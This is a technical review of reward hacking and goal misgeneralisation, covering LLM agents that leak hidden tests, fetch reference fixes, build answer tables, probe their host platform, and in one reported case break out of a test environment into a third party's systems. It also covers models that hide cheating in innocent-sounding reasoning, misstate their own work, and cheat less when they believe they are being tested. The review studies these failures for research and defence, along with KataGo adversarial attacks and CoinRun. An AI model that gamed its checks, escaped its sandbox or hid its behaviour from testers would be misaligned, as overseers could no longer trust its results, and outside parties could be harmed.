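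Training time and precision of control are measures of capability that matter alongside network size. In Riverraid, one flawed reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. Larger networks did not exploit it, but agents trained for longer did, and the intended reward rose at first and then fell. Giving a car finer control of its acceleration also lowered the intended reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

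All nine rewards were badly chosen on purpose, so verification would not have helped. But some Riverraid agents, rewarded for surviving without shooting, also found a simulator bug that nobody had planted. It froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

These are small problems, and four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew. But the abrupt cases weaken a method that looked promising for simulators, training a second policy to search for faults. If the second policy is smaller than the final one, it could learn to merge into traffic as intended and expose no faults. It has to be about as capable as the final policy to give a useful warning.

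### 305 repairs in one training run

Language models have more ways to cheat, because their environment is often a working computer with files, tools and sometimes a network connection. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training run used 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks, from writing compilers to betting on cricket.

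Staff audited the environments before training. During training, they repeated the audit every one to three days, using records of 10,000 to 100,000 agent sessions each time. They looked for crashes, traces of known tricks, and events that should be impossible, such as a session with two final results. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer had earned it. They reconstructed the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it actually did.

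During the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many addressed crashes and other ordinary defects. The table lists the kinds of fault that affected scores, and an environment can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Kind | Environments repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback revealed the reference answer or hidden tests | reward code | 60 |
| Correct work misgraded, or task impossible | reward code | 34 |
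| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | badly chosen reward | 16 |
| Work passed to an existing program instead of written from scratch | reward code | 15 |
| Solution available in files, project history or online | simulator | 14 |
| Reward for the wrong thing, such as making more tool calls | badly chosen reward | 11 |
| Stored table of answers | reward code | 2 |

Leaked answers were the most widespread problem. Graders returned hidden information in their feedback, in error messages or in data attached to a result. A programmer who reads the grader may miss the leak because the scoring itself is correct.

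When the team closed one route, the agents often found another. The team removed later versions of each project from the history stored in the container because they included the official fix. In one audit after that change, 24 of 66 sessions in a set of software tasks fetched the fix or the project from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some tasks need to download packages, so the team could not always cut off the network entirely and wrote rules about which addresses each task may reach.

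The largest distortion came from an environment in which agents write a C compiler. The test programs were public, and an agent might store the expected outputs, so the graders also ran each compiler on altered copies of the tests. These alterations only changed names and spacing. One agent built a table that recognised all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table fail on 98.6% of the programs, but Zarov and colleagues think the only complete remedy is to write new test programs for every build.

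That grader had passed a reasonable review. Somebody had anticipated the attack and written a defence, but it was too weak. In another case, agents had to write a database server in Rust, inside a sandbox that should have blocked other languages. The sandbox never started, the grader carried on without it, and one "Rust" server was actually a wrapper around a Python program.

Testers could have found other faults with little effort before training. In an environment for writing a graphics driver, the correct result in 93% of the visible test cases for one function is to report failure. The three highest-scoring drivers, with scores between 0.71 and 0.76, always reported failure from this function, while the best genuine implementation scored 0.37. A tester who submitted an always-failing driver on the first day would have found this fault. The team now requires that empty, constant and always-failing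 submissions score about zero.

The choice of formula matters here. One environment asked agents to tell valid cryptographic data from invalid data, and multiplied the success rates on the two groups. A program that always answers "valid" gets $1 \times 0 = 0$, as it should, but a coin flip gets $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. In a simulation, the coin-flipper scored about 12,200, compared with 1,500 for a partial but genuine solution. Youden's $J$, one of the replacements the team used, adds the rates and subtracts one:

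$$J = p_{\text{valid}} + p_{\text{invalid}} - 1.$$

It gives zero to both the constant answer ($1 + 0 - 1$) and the coin flip ($0.5 + 0.5 - 1$). The faulty environment's code multiplied correctly, so the fault was in the choice of reward.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many classes of fault first appeared in the agents' sessions rather than in code review. They don't report how many faults the initial audit removed, so we can't calculate from their figures what share of faults testers find first. But they do show that the audit before training missed many faults. As with rare simulator faults, a policy in training makes far more attempts than testers do.

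The repairs caused problems too. In 23 environments the team had to fix checks that blocked honest work or graders that hid results. Crashes also distorted training when an environment gave a score of zero to a session that had failed to run. Because some ways of working cause more crashes, training would have discouraged them for no good reason.

In 25 environments, some agents went beyond their task and probed the platform that hosted them, for instance by trying to stop the program that ran their commands. Each successful attempt of this kind only ended the agent's own session, and the team found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a far more serious case from July 2026. While looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of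 a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. The fault was in the environment's isolation.

### How common the shortcuts are

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often software-repair agents took particular shortcuts before defences were in place, which counts of repaired environments don't show. Agents read the project's history for hints in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. The width of the ranges suggests that a single rate of cheating would be misleading. The paper does not explain what separates the low end from the high end.

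About 2.5% of the tasks inspected had a grader that applied the reference fix before running the tests. Such a grader can pass an agent that has done nothing. If all attempts pass, the policy learns nothing from the task, but the task still inflates the average reward. The filter that Du and colleagues used would usually remove such a task, because it kept only tasks that a model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. It would not remove a task with a loophole that a model finds only some of the time.

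Du and colleagues place their defences outside the agent's reach. The container hides the project's history until grading. A separate process that the agent cannot modify controls the network, and the tests are added only after the agent has finished. These measures address known exploits, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee protection against others.

### Repairing the environment during training

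If a policy in training finds faults that auditors miss, engineers can use it as a detector and repair the environment during training. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Tencent in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 8,000 honest and 3,000 cheating examples, so that it did not have to discover cheating from scratch. They then trained it on 256 coding tasks from eight families, each with its own kind of loophole, such as editable tests or a file that exposed expected answers. A separate checker, not used in training, counted an attempt as a hack if the attempt passed the task's tests but was wrong.

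With no defence, there was little cheating in the first 50 steps. Cheating then rose steeply, making up 66% of attempts in the last ten of the 160 steps. An engineer who watched only the first 50 steps would have seen no reason to intervene.

In the online method, a detector program checks passing attempts for signs of cheating, such as changes to protected files. A flagged attempt keeps its reward, because a penalty would favour cheating that the detector misses. A second language model then proposes a repair to the environment. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task description and existing tests intact, makes the exploit fail, and still lets known good solutions pass. If the detector flags a correct solution by mistake, no repair should meet these conditions, since it would have to reject that solution and accept another that behaves the same way. The detector made 448 such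 mistakes in two runs, and the checks rejected every resulting repair. Successful repairs can also be copied to tasks with a similar structure.

Repairing a loophole changes what the policy learns because it changes each attempt's advantage. Suppose two of ten attempts are honest and eight exploit the same loophole. Before the repair, all ten score 1, so the policy learns nothing. After the repair, the exploits score 0, so each honest attempt has an advantage of 2 and each exploit has an advantage of $-0.5$.

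| Method | Hacks during training | Hacks on new, unrepaired tasks | New tasks solved honestly within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Repair started after the policy had learned to cheat | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

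Lu and colleagues take the second row as evidence that repair before training is not enough. The repair model probed each task using the untrained policy and fixed only nine of the 256. But the third row supports the auditors. Copying a few early repairs to similar tasks secured 192 tasks, and cheating never became widespread, even though two whole families remained exploitable. Online repair fixed those too, and its policy solved more new tasks, although the 95% intervals for 41.7% and 46.7% overlap widely. Each method seems to have had only one training run. On these results, testers do not need to find every fault before training, as long as too few remain for the policy to learn a general habit of cheating.

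In the last row, Lu and colleagues switched on the repairs for a policy that had already learned to cheat. Hacks on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the policy still cheated 85.7% of the time on new, unrepaired tasks. The training rate fell partly because an attempt counts as a hack only if it passes the tests. The rate drops as soon as the tests reject the trick, even if the policy keeps trying it. A training log from a repaired environment can therefore contain no hacks even if the policy still cheats wherever it can.

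Weak test suites needed a different repair because the environment's files contained no errors to fix. The 32 tasks in this group had only two or three tests each. One required computing a quantity that, for numbers of the form $2^k - 1$, equals the largest divisor smaller than the number itself. The public tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy learned to return 1 for all such numbers, which is wrong for 15, where the answer is 5. The detector found such cases by running the policy's passing programs on new inputs and looking for differences in their outputs, and the repair model then wrote extra tests. This cut the share of hacks from 22.3% to 2.1%. If all the passing programs had made the same mistake, the comparison would have missed it, although a further check of the outputs against the task description might still have caught it.

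Penalising the policy instead of repairing the environment had mixed results. When a language model read the policy's reasoning and penalised suspected cheating, the policy kept cheating but described it in innocent terms. The share of passing attempts whose code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. Penalties based on what the code did when it ran stopped the cheating almost completely, but they also applied to many solutions that were correct but slow, and the policy solved fewer new tasks.

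### Do the newest models cheat less?

Developers can reply that these problems are becoming less common. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report is very probably the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026. One of the tests covers reward hacking in 20 models. The published rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, with five runs of each variant.

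OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. InternetUA reported rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had 8.0% on Gray Swan's list. The large differences are too big to be noise, but the small ones mean less because each scenario makes up 4% of the average. A rate of 4.1% could come from an agent that nearly always cheats in one scenario or from one that cheats occasionally in many.

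The rates are lower than those reported a few months earlier. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), written for the security company Dreadnode, examined 22 models on 23 such tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The tests differ too much to measure a trend, but they make it unlikely that cheating was already rare that summer.

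A measured rate of cheating depends on three things. Let $h$ be the share of tasks in which the policy could cheat, $u$ the share of those in which it does, and $d$ the share of its cheating that testers detect. The measured rate is

$$r = h\,u\,d.$$

Suppose 40% of tasks have a loophole, the policy exploits half of them, and the testers detect every exploit. The measured rate of cheating is then 20%. Repairing half the loopholes would lower it to 10%, and so would training the policy to exploit loopholes half as often. But in a new environment where every task has a loophole, the policy that wasn't retrained would still cheat on half of the tasks, while the retrained one would cheat on a quarter.

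Gray Swan runs every model on the same scenarios. If each scenario offers a way to cheat, $h$ is 1 for every model, and a lower rate means a lower $u$ or $d$. The rate is therefore evidence about the policies, but not about how many faults remain in the environments where OpenAI and Anthropic trained them. A developer could reach 0.8% by repairing its training environments, training the model to leave loopholes alone, or doing both.

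A fall in $d$ would also look like progress. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacks have grown more sophisticated as models have become more capable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports almost missing some of Fable 5.2's hacks on another, unfinished benchmark. The model's cheating rate was close to zero in most of the benchmark's environments, and the flagged cases looked like errors by the automatic grader. A closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had claimed to use numbers that differed from those in its code. It cheated in about 10% of runs on that benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's test.

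Whether a model cheats can also depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In one environment built to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Anthropic's own audits suggest the same problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the related model Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct the measured rates for it.

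Some apparent cheating comes from an unclear task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, and Astra used the engine in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, and a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still avoid it in all five about one time in 20, but the change in the specification clearly altered what the policy did. Astra's failure to disclose the engine makes it harder to accept that it simply misunderstood the task, though it does not rule that out.

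Clearer instructions help less when a model already knows what it is not supposed to do. Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when given the warnings. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test equipment. This shift resembles what the agents in the Avalon run did when engineers closed a route.

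Training methods are improving as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to lose data, exceed its access or get around controls in realistic work settings. Hu and colleagues propose a method that confines what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In small models with simple detectors, the method also removed hacks the detectors had missed.

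These results support the view that repair and training reduce cheating, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is hard to explain by test awareness alone. They give less support to checking only the environment. A company can tolerate some faults in its reward code if its policy doesn't exploit them, but it can only find out whether that is so by testing the policy in conditions that the policy does not recognise as a test. The faults also remain in the environment, so another model trained there can still learn to use them.

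## Flawed policies from correct environments

The training premise, that training yields a policy that does well throughout the environment, can be false even when the simulator and reward code have no faults and the policy is deployed in the same environment it trained in. Go is the cleanest test of this premise because the rules are short, a program can apply them exactly, and a tournament game is the same game as a training game.

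Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes its stones. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and before each move a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

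### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to exploit the weaknesses of one particular policy. The adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early version without search and later the strongest version with a lot of search. The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but they did not use its weights. Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

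The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. KataGo beats professionals, yet the adversary plays Go badly. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, on a public server where it played more than 2,300 games.

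The adversary wins by what the researchers call a cyclic attack. In a game that an expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its place would also have been well ahead. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small group in one corner, which by normal standards was already lost. KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly encircled KataGo's surrounding stones, which by then formed a loop. KataGo could have saved the loop at any time before move 189 with moves that the expert thought a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, lost the whole loop, and could not make up the deficit in the remaining 109 moves. In such games KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

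People can learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program on the same server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the best human players hardly ever beat these programs.

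More search helps KataGo avoid these losses but does not prevent them all. From each of ten lost games, the expert picked the last position in which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. But the adversary trained against heavier search set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

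None of this involves a fault in the rules, the scoring or the code that applies them, so an inspector of the game's code would have found nothing to correct. The adversary only places stones and passes, and every position it reaches is legal and could have arisen in self-play. But KataGo's opponent is also part of its environment, and in training it met only copies of itself. The result therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that KataGo trained on the right game but against too few kinds of player. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so this choice of training opponents was not obviously a mistake.

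### Why the network misjudges loops

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from its near neighbours. To count a group's liberties, the network has to pass running totals from stone to stone. That works when the group branches like a tree, but in a loop the network can count the same liberties more than once. If a loop has six liberties and the network keeps no record of which ones it has counted, the total reaches six after one lap and twelve after two, so a group in danger looks safe.

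Wu's evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when one edits the position to break the loop, even if the stones inside stay surrounded. Wang and colleagues found something similar within the network. Changing a single stone to break the loop barely changed the state of the game, but strongly changed a few channels (sets of intermediate results) in the 26th layer.

The second part of the explanation is that large, vulnerable loops are rare. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. A counting method that fails only on these loops therefore works in more than 99.9% of games, so training did little to favor a more complicated one. Wu puts the probability that this account is broadly right at over 70%.

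If KataGo lost every game with such a loop, its win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Which rules are the correct ones?

Before the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues found another attack that started an argument about whether KataGo had really lost. The adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones through the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes, as a human might when clearly winning. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the scoring program awards the adversary the win.

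The result depends on the scoring rules. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones could not escape capture and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, standard for computer Go, omit this step, so a few doomed stones can deprive a player of the points for a whole region. Wang and colleagues used a version that removes doomed stones only when the surrounding group could not be captured even if its owner passed on every turn. KataGo had not yet met this condition.

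Several Go players objected in the discussion of *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, pointing out that KataGo had won the games under the rules people use. One argued that KataGo had behaved just as its human users would want and deserved credit for it. A member of the research team replied that KataGo had trained under many rule sets, that its network receives the current rules as an input, and that it would not have won these games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported. The researchers had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents.

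The reply is convincing about KataGo's training, because the program lost under rules it had practised. It does not settle which rules are the right ones, even for a game whose rules are this short. The scoring code met its specification, so verification would succeed under either view. Validating the specification requires deciding what KataGo is for. If it is meant to play people, passing was reasonable and the specification was wrong, but if it is meant to win under Tromp-Taylor rules, the specification was right and the policy was flawed.

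The first attack is also weak in practice. It works against KataGo without search, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it reaches its limit at around eight visits per move. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new adversary against this protected version, and it discovered the cyclic attack. The scoring dispute doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, because that attack actually captures KataGo's stones.

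### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three ways to train away a known flaw, and trained new adversaries against each.

Wu had tried the simplest defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from hand-written positions that contained a dangerous loop, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but training it further against the improved networks produced variants that won. After Wu added positions from two of the new attacks, another variant, which builds a larger loop, beat the next network.

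The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, the researchers replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information with any other. They had to train this program themselves, and it reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 visits.

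| Defence | Attack | Adversary's wins | Visits per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions, to December 2023 | variant of the cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on loop positions, to December 2023 | "gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on more positions, to May 2024 | larger loop | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ninth adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
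| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | variant of the cyclic attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The transformer result is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation about convolution, but not the part about rare data. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

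In the gift attack, which doesn't involve loops, KataGo sacrifices two stones for no benefit and would then need to recapture one. It can't, because the superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. The sacrifice brings one of the adversary's lost groups back to life. In one of the games that *Positional adversarial training* describes, KataGo made this mistake at move 344 and again at move 366, after which it was losing. The training environment included the superko rule, and KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, but the policy still did not take the rule into account when it made these sacrifices.

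The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and Pelrine's attempts at the gift attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Defending against any one fixed attack also took few resources. But what KataGo learned about one loop did not carry over to loops of another shape, although people who understand the trick hardly notice the difference. The networks in these tests date from 2022 to 2024 and KataGo has trained further since, so the exact win rates may not hold for today's version.

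A warehouse robot has no opponent studying its weaknesses, so its owner may accept the risk if dangerous situations turn up by chance in fewer than one shift in 1,000. But a policy can fail badly even without an adversary if an ordinary change in conditions makes a rare situation common.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The game generates new levels automatically, so the agent can't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

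The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Forgetting how to jump would be a different and usually less worrying failure, because the agent would merely get stuck.

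When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, so it had not even learned to reach the wall. The training algorithm also includes a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Training with the same correct reward had taught the agent to move right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned about the coin.

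A policy that only runs right will often touch the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent collected the coin in 59% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that measures accidental contact. The agent kept moving right after passing the coin. A tester who looked only at the 59% might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin but often missed it.

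In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, nothing distinguished "get the coin" from "run right". Suppose instead that the designers had moved the coin in one training level per thousand, and count a collected coin as 1. A perfect policy then averages 1. A policy that merely runs to the end, and never touches a moved coin, averages

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0 = 0.999.$$

The policy's regret is the gap between its return in a situation and the best possible return there. This regret is 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the moved ones. The policy's average return looks excellent with or without accidental contact. With contact at the rate in the replication, the average would be about 0.9996 and the regret in a moved level about 0.41.

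The two policies are also hard to tell apart by their averages. A test on 1,000 random levels has a 37% chance of including no level with a moved coin. Real agents also sometimes die for unrelated reasons, such as falling into a pit. If both policies die this way in 5% of levels, a tester would need about 380,000 levels for each policy before a difference of 0.001 equaled two standard errors. Looking separately at the levels with a moved coin would expose the runner at once, but only a tester who already suspects that the coin's position matters would sort the results that way.

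*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the simulator, the reward and the starting conditions stayed the same as in training. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but they protect it from monsters. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always present and shields are worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent had put itself in a situation it had rarely seen in training.

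In another case from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, a second program that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a program that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included the rewards it had received. The reward code was correct throughout, but this did not help because the agent was no longer being trained and had never needed to consult the reward to choose which program to follow.

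### Policies with equal return

These examples have the same mathematical cause. As in the theorem on hackable rewards, a policy's expected return $J(\pi)$ is a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts. If the policy never reaches a state in training, the counts for that state are zero, so what the policy would do there has no effect on $J$. If a parcel robot with four commands never reaches 20 of the warehouse's possible states, there are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, ways to assign commands to those states. All the resulting policies have the same return, including any that would drive the robot into a wall.

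Checking the environment means examining the simulator's transition function and the reward function $R$. Even a perfect check leaves those trillion policies tied, because the environment gives them the same score. For states that the policy rarely reaches, the tie is only approximate, as with the runner that averages 0.999, but training that stops slightly short of the optimum may not break it.

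The network's design, its random starting weights and the algorithm that adjusts them determine which of the tied policies it learns. In states it didn't visit during training, the network extends whatever pattern it has learned. The extension is often sensible, which is why trained policies can work in new situations, but the pattern may not be the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so nobody could have predicted this choice by reading the reward code.

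"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" predicts that agents will learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that they can achieve more often along the way. In one of its experiments, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for opening chests. It was trained with few keys and many chests. When given many keys and few chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, including the ones it could not use. An auditor can use this prediction to look for features that coincide with the reward in training. However, it is a hypothesis about learning algorithms, and inspecting the environment does not confirm it.

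### Does more variety repair the problem?

The natural reply is that the training levels were too narrow, and there is good evidence for this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent's errors fell sharply, and doing so in more levels reduced them further. Shah and colleagues' apple collector behaved properly when it trained on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25, because it then practised without monsters around.

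Both repairs came after somebody had seen the failure and knew what to vary. CoinRun's makers had already designed a wide variety of levels to test whether agents generalise. The levels varied in their platforms, pits and enemies, so the agent learned to handle those. A warehouse company could likewise randomise the shelves, the orders and the slipperiness of the floor, but leave the packing station by the north wall in every layout. Its robot might then learn to take parcels north rather than to the packing station.

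A small amount of variety may also not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze where a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies in one corner. Ordinary training on random levels led to the wrong goal until the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% of them. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. Nobody can say in advance what share a new task will need.

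### Training against the worst level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to change what training aims at. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, its regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average of $V$ over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

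$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

In the coin example, the policy that runs right has an average return of 0.999, which is nearly the best possible, but a largest regret of 1, which is the worst possible. The new training is like a contest in which an adversary picks the levels. As long as the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the coin has moved, so those levels are no longer rare in training.

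Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about this. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that perfectly pursues the substitute goal falls short on the true goal by more than $C$. In all other levels, a policy that perfectly pursues the substitute goal also perfectly pursues the true one. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of later use, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training never quite reaches the optimum, so they allow it to stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best value.

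The first theorem shows that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, ordinary training may end with a policy that perfectly pursues the substitute goal in later use and falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$. This is possible because losing everything in a share $\alpha$ of the levels lowers the average training score by at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, a policy within a thousandth of the best training score can fall short on the true goal by more than 0.9 in later use. Whether training produces such a policy depends on how the network learns.

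The second theorem shows that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return in later use, whatever the mix of levels. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the best minimax regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore in any mixture of them. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the policy's average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, even if the coin moves.

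The guarantee rests on several assumptions. Later use may change how often each level occurs, but it must not introduce levels that the training simulator can't produce, so the guarantee doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the world. The reward has to be correct in rare levels as well as common ones. This is demanding because the adversary sends the agent to unusual parts of the environment, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes. If the policy can't see everything relevant about the level, the bound gets worse by the regret that no policy could avoid. If the adversary finds a level that is only close to the worst, the bound weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

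Two of the theorem's assumptions are close to the simulator premise and the reward premise. Thoroughly checking the environment would therefore establish much of what the theorem needs, but not the remaining condition, that training has found a policy with low regret in every level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two existing methods that favour high-regret levels. Both methods store levels on which the agent did badly and replay them, and one also edits stored levels to make new ones. They tested both methods in three grid worlds, with distinguishing levels making up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the underlying supply.

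In most cases, both methods picked distinguishing levels more often than chance and learned the right goal at shares where ordinary training failed. For example, all the regret-based methods succeeded at a 1% share in the maze with cheese in the corner. The best combination was robust in all three worlds at every share tested above zero. But it combined the editing method with an exact calculation of each level's best possible return, which is possible only because the worlds are small enough for a graph algorithm to solve.

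Without the exact calculation, the methods estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. If an agent has never found the moved coin, both returns are 0, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary gets no reward for choosing that level again. In the game with keys and chests, where an agent seldom scores well by chance in the distinguishing levels, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

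The adversary also has to encounter the right levels, and a method that only replays levels can't use one that never turns up. The second method, which edits levels, could learn the right goal even if the original supply contained no distinguishing levels, as long as its edits were able to create them. That again depends on the simulator's designers having let the coin's position vary.

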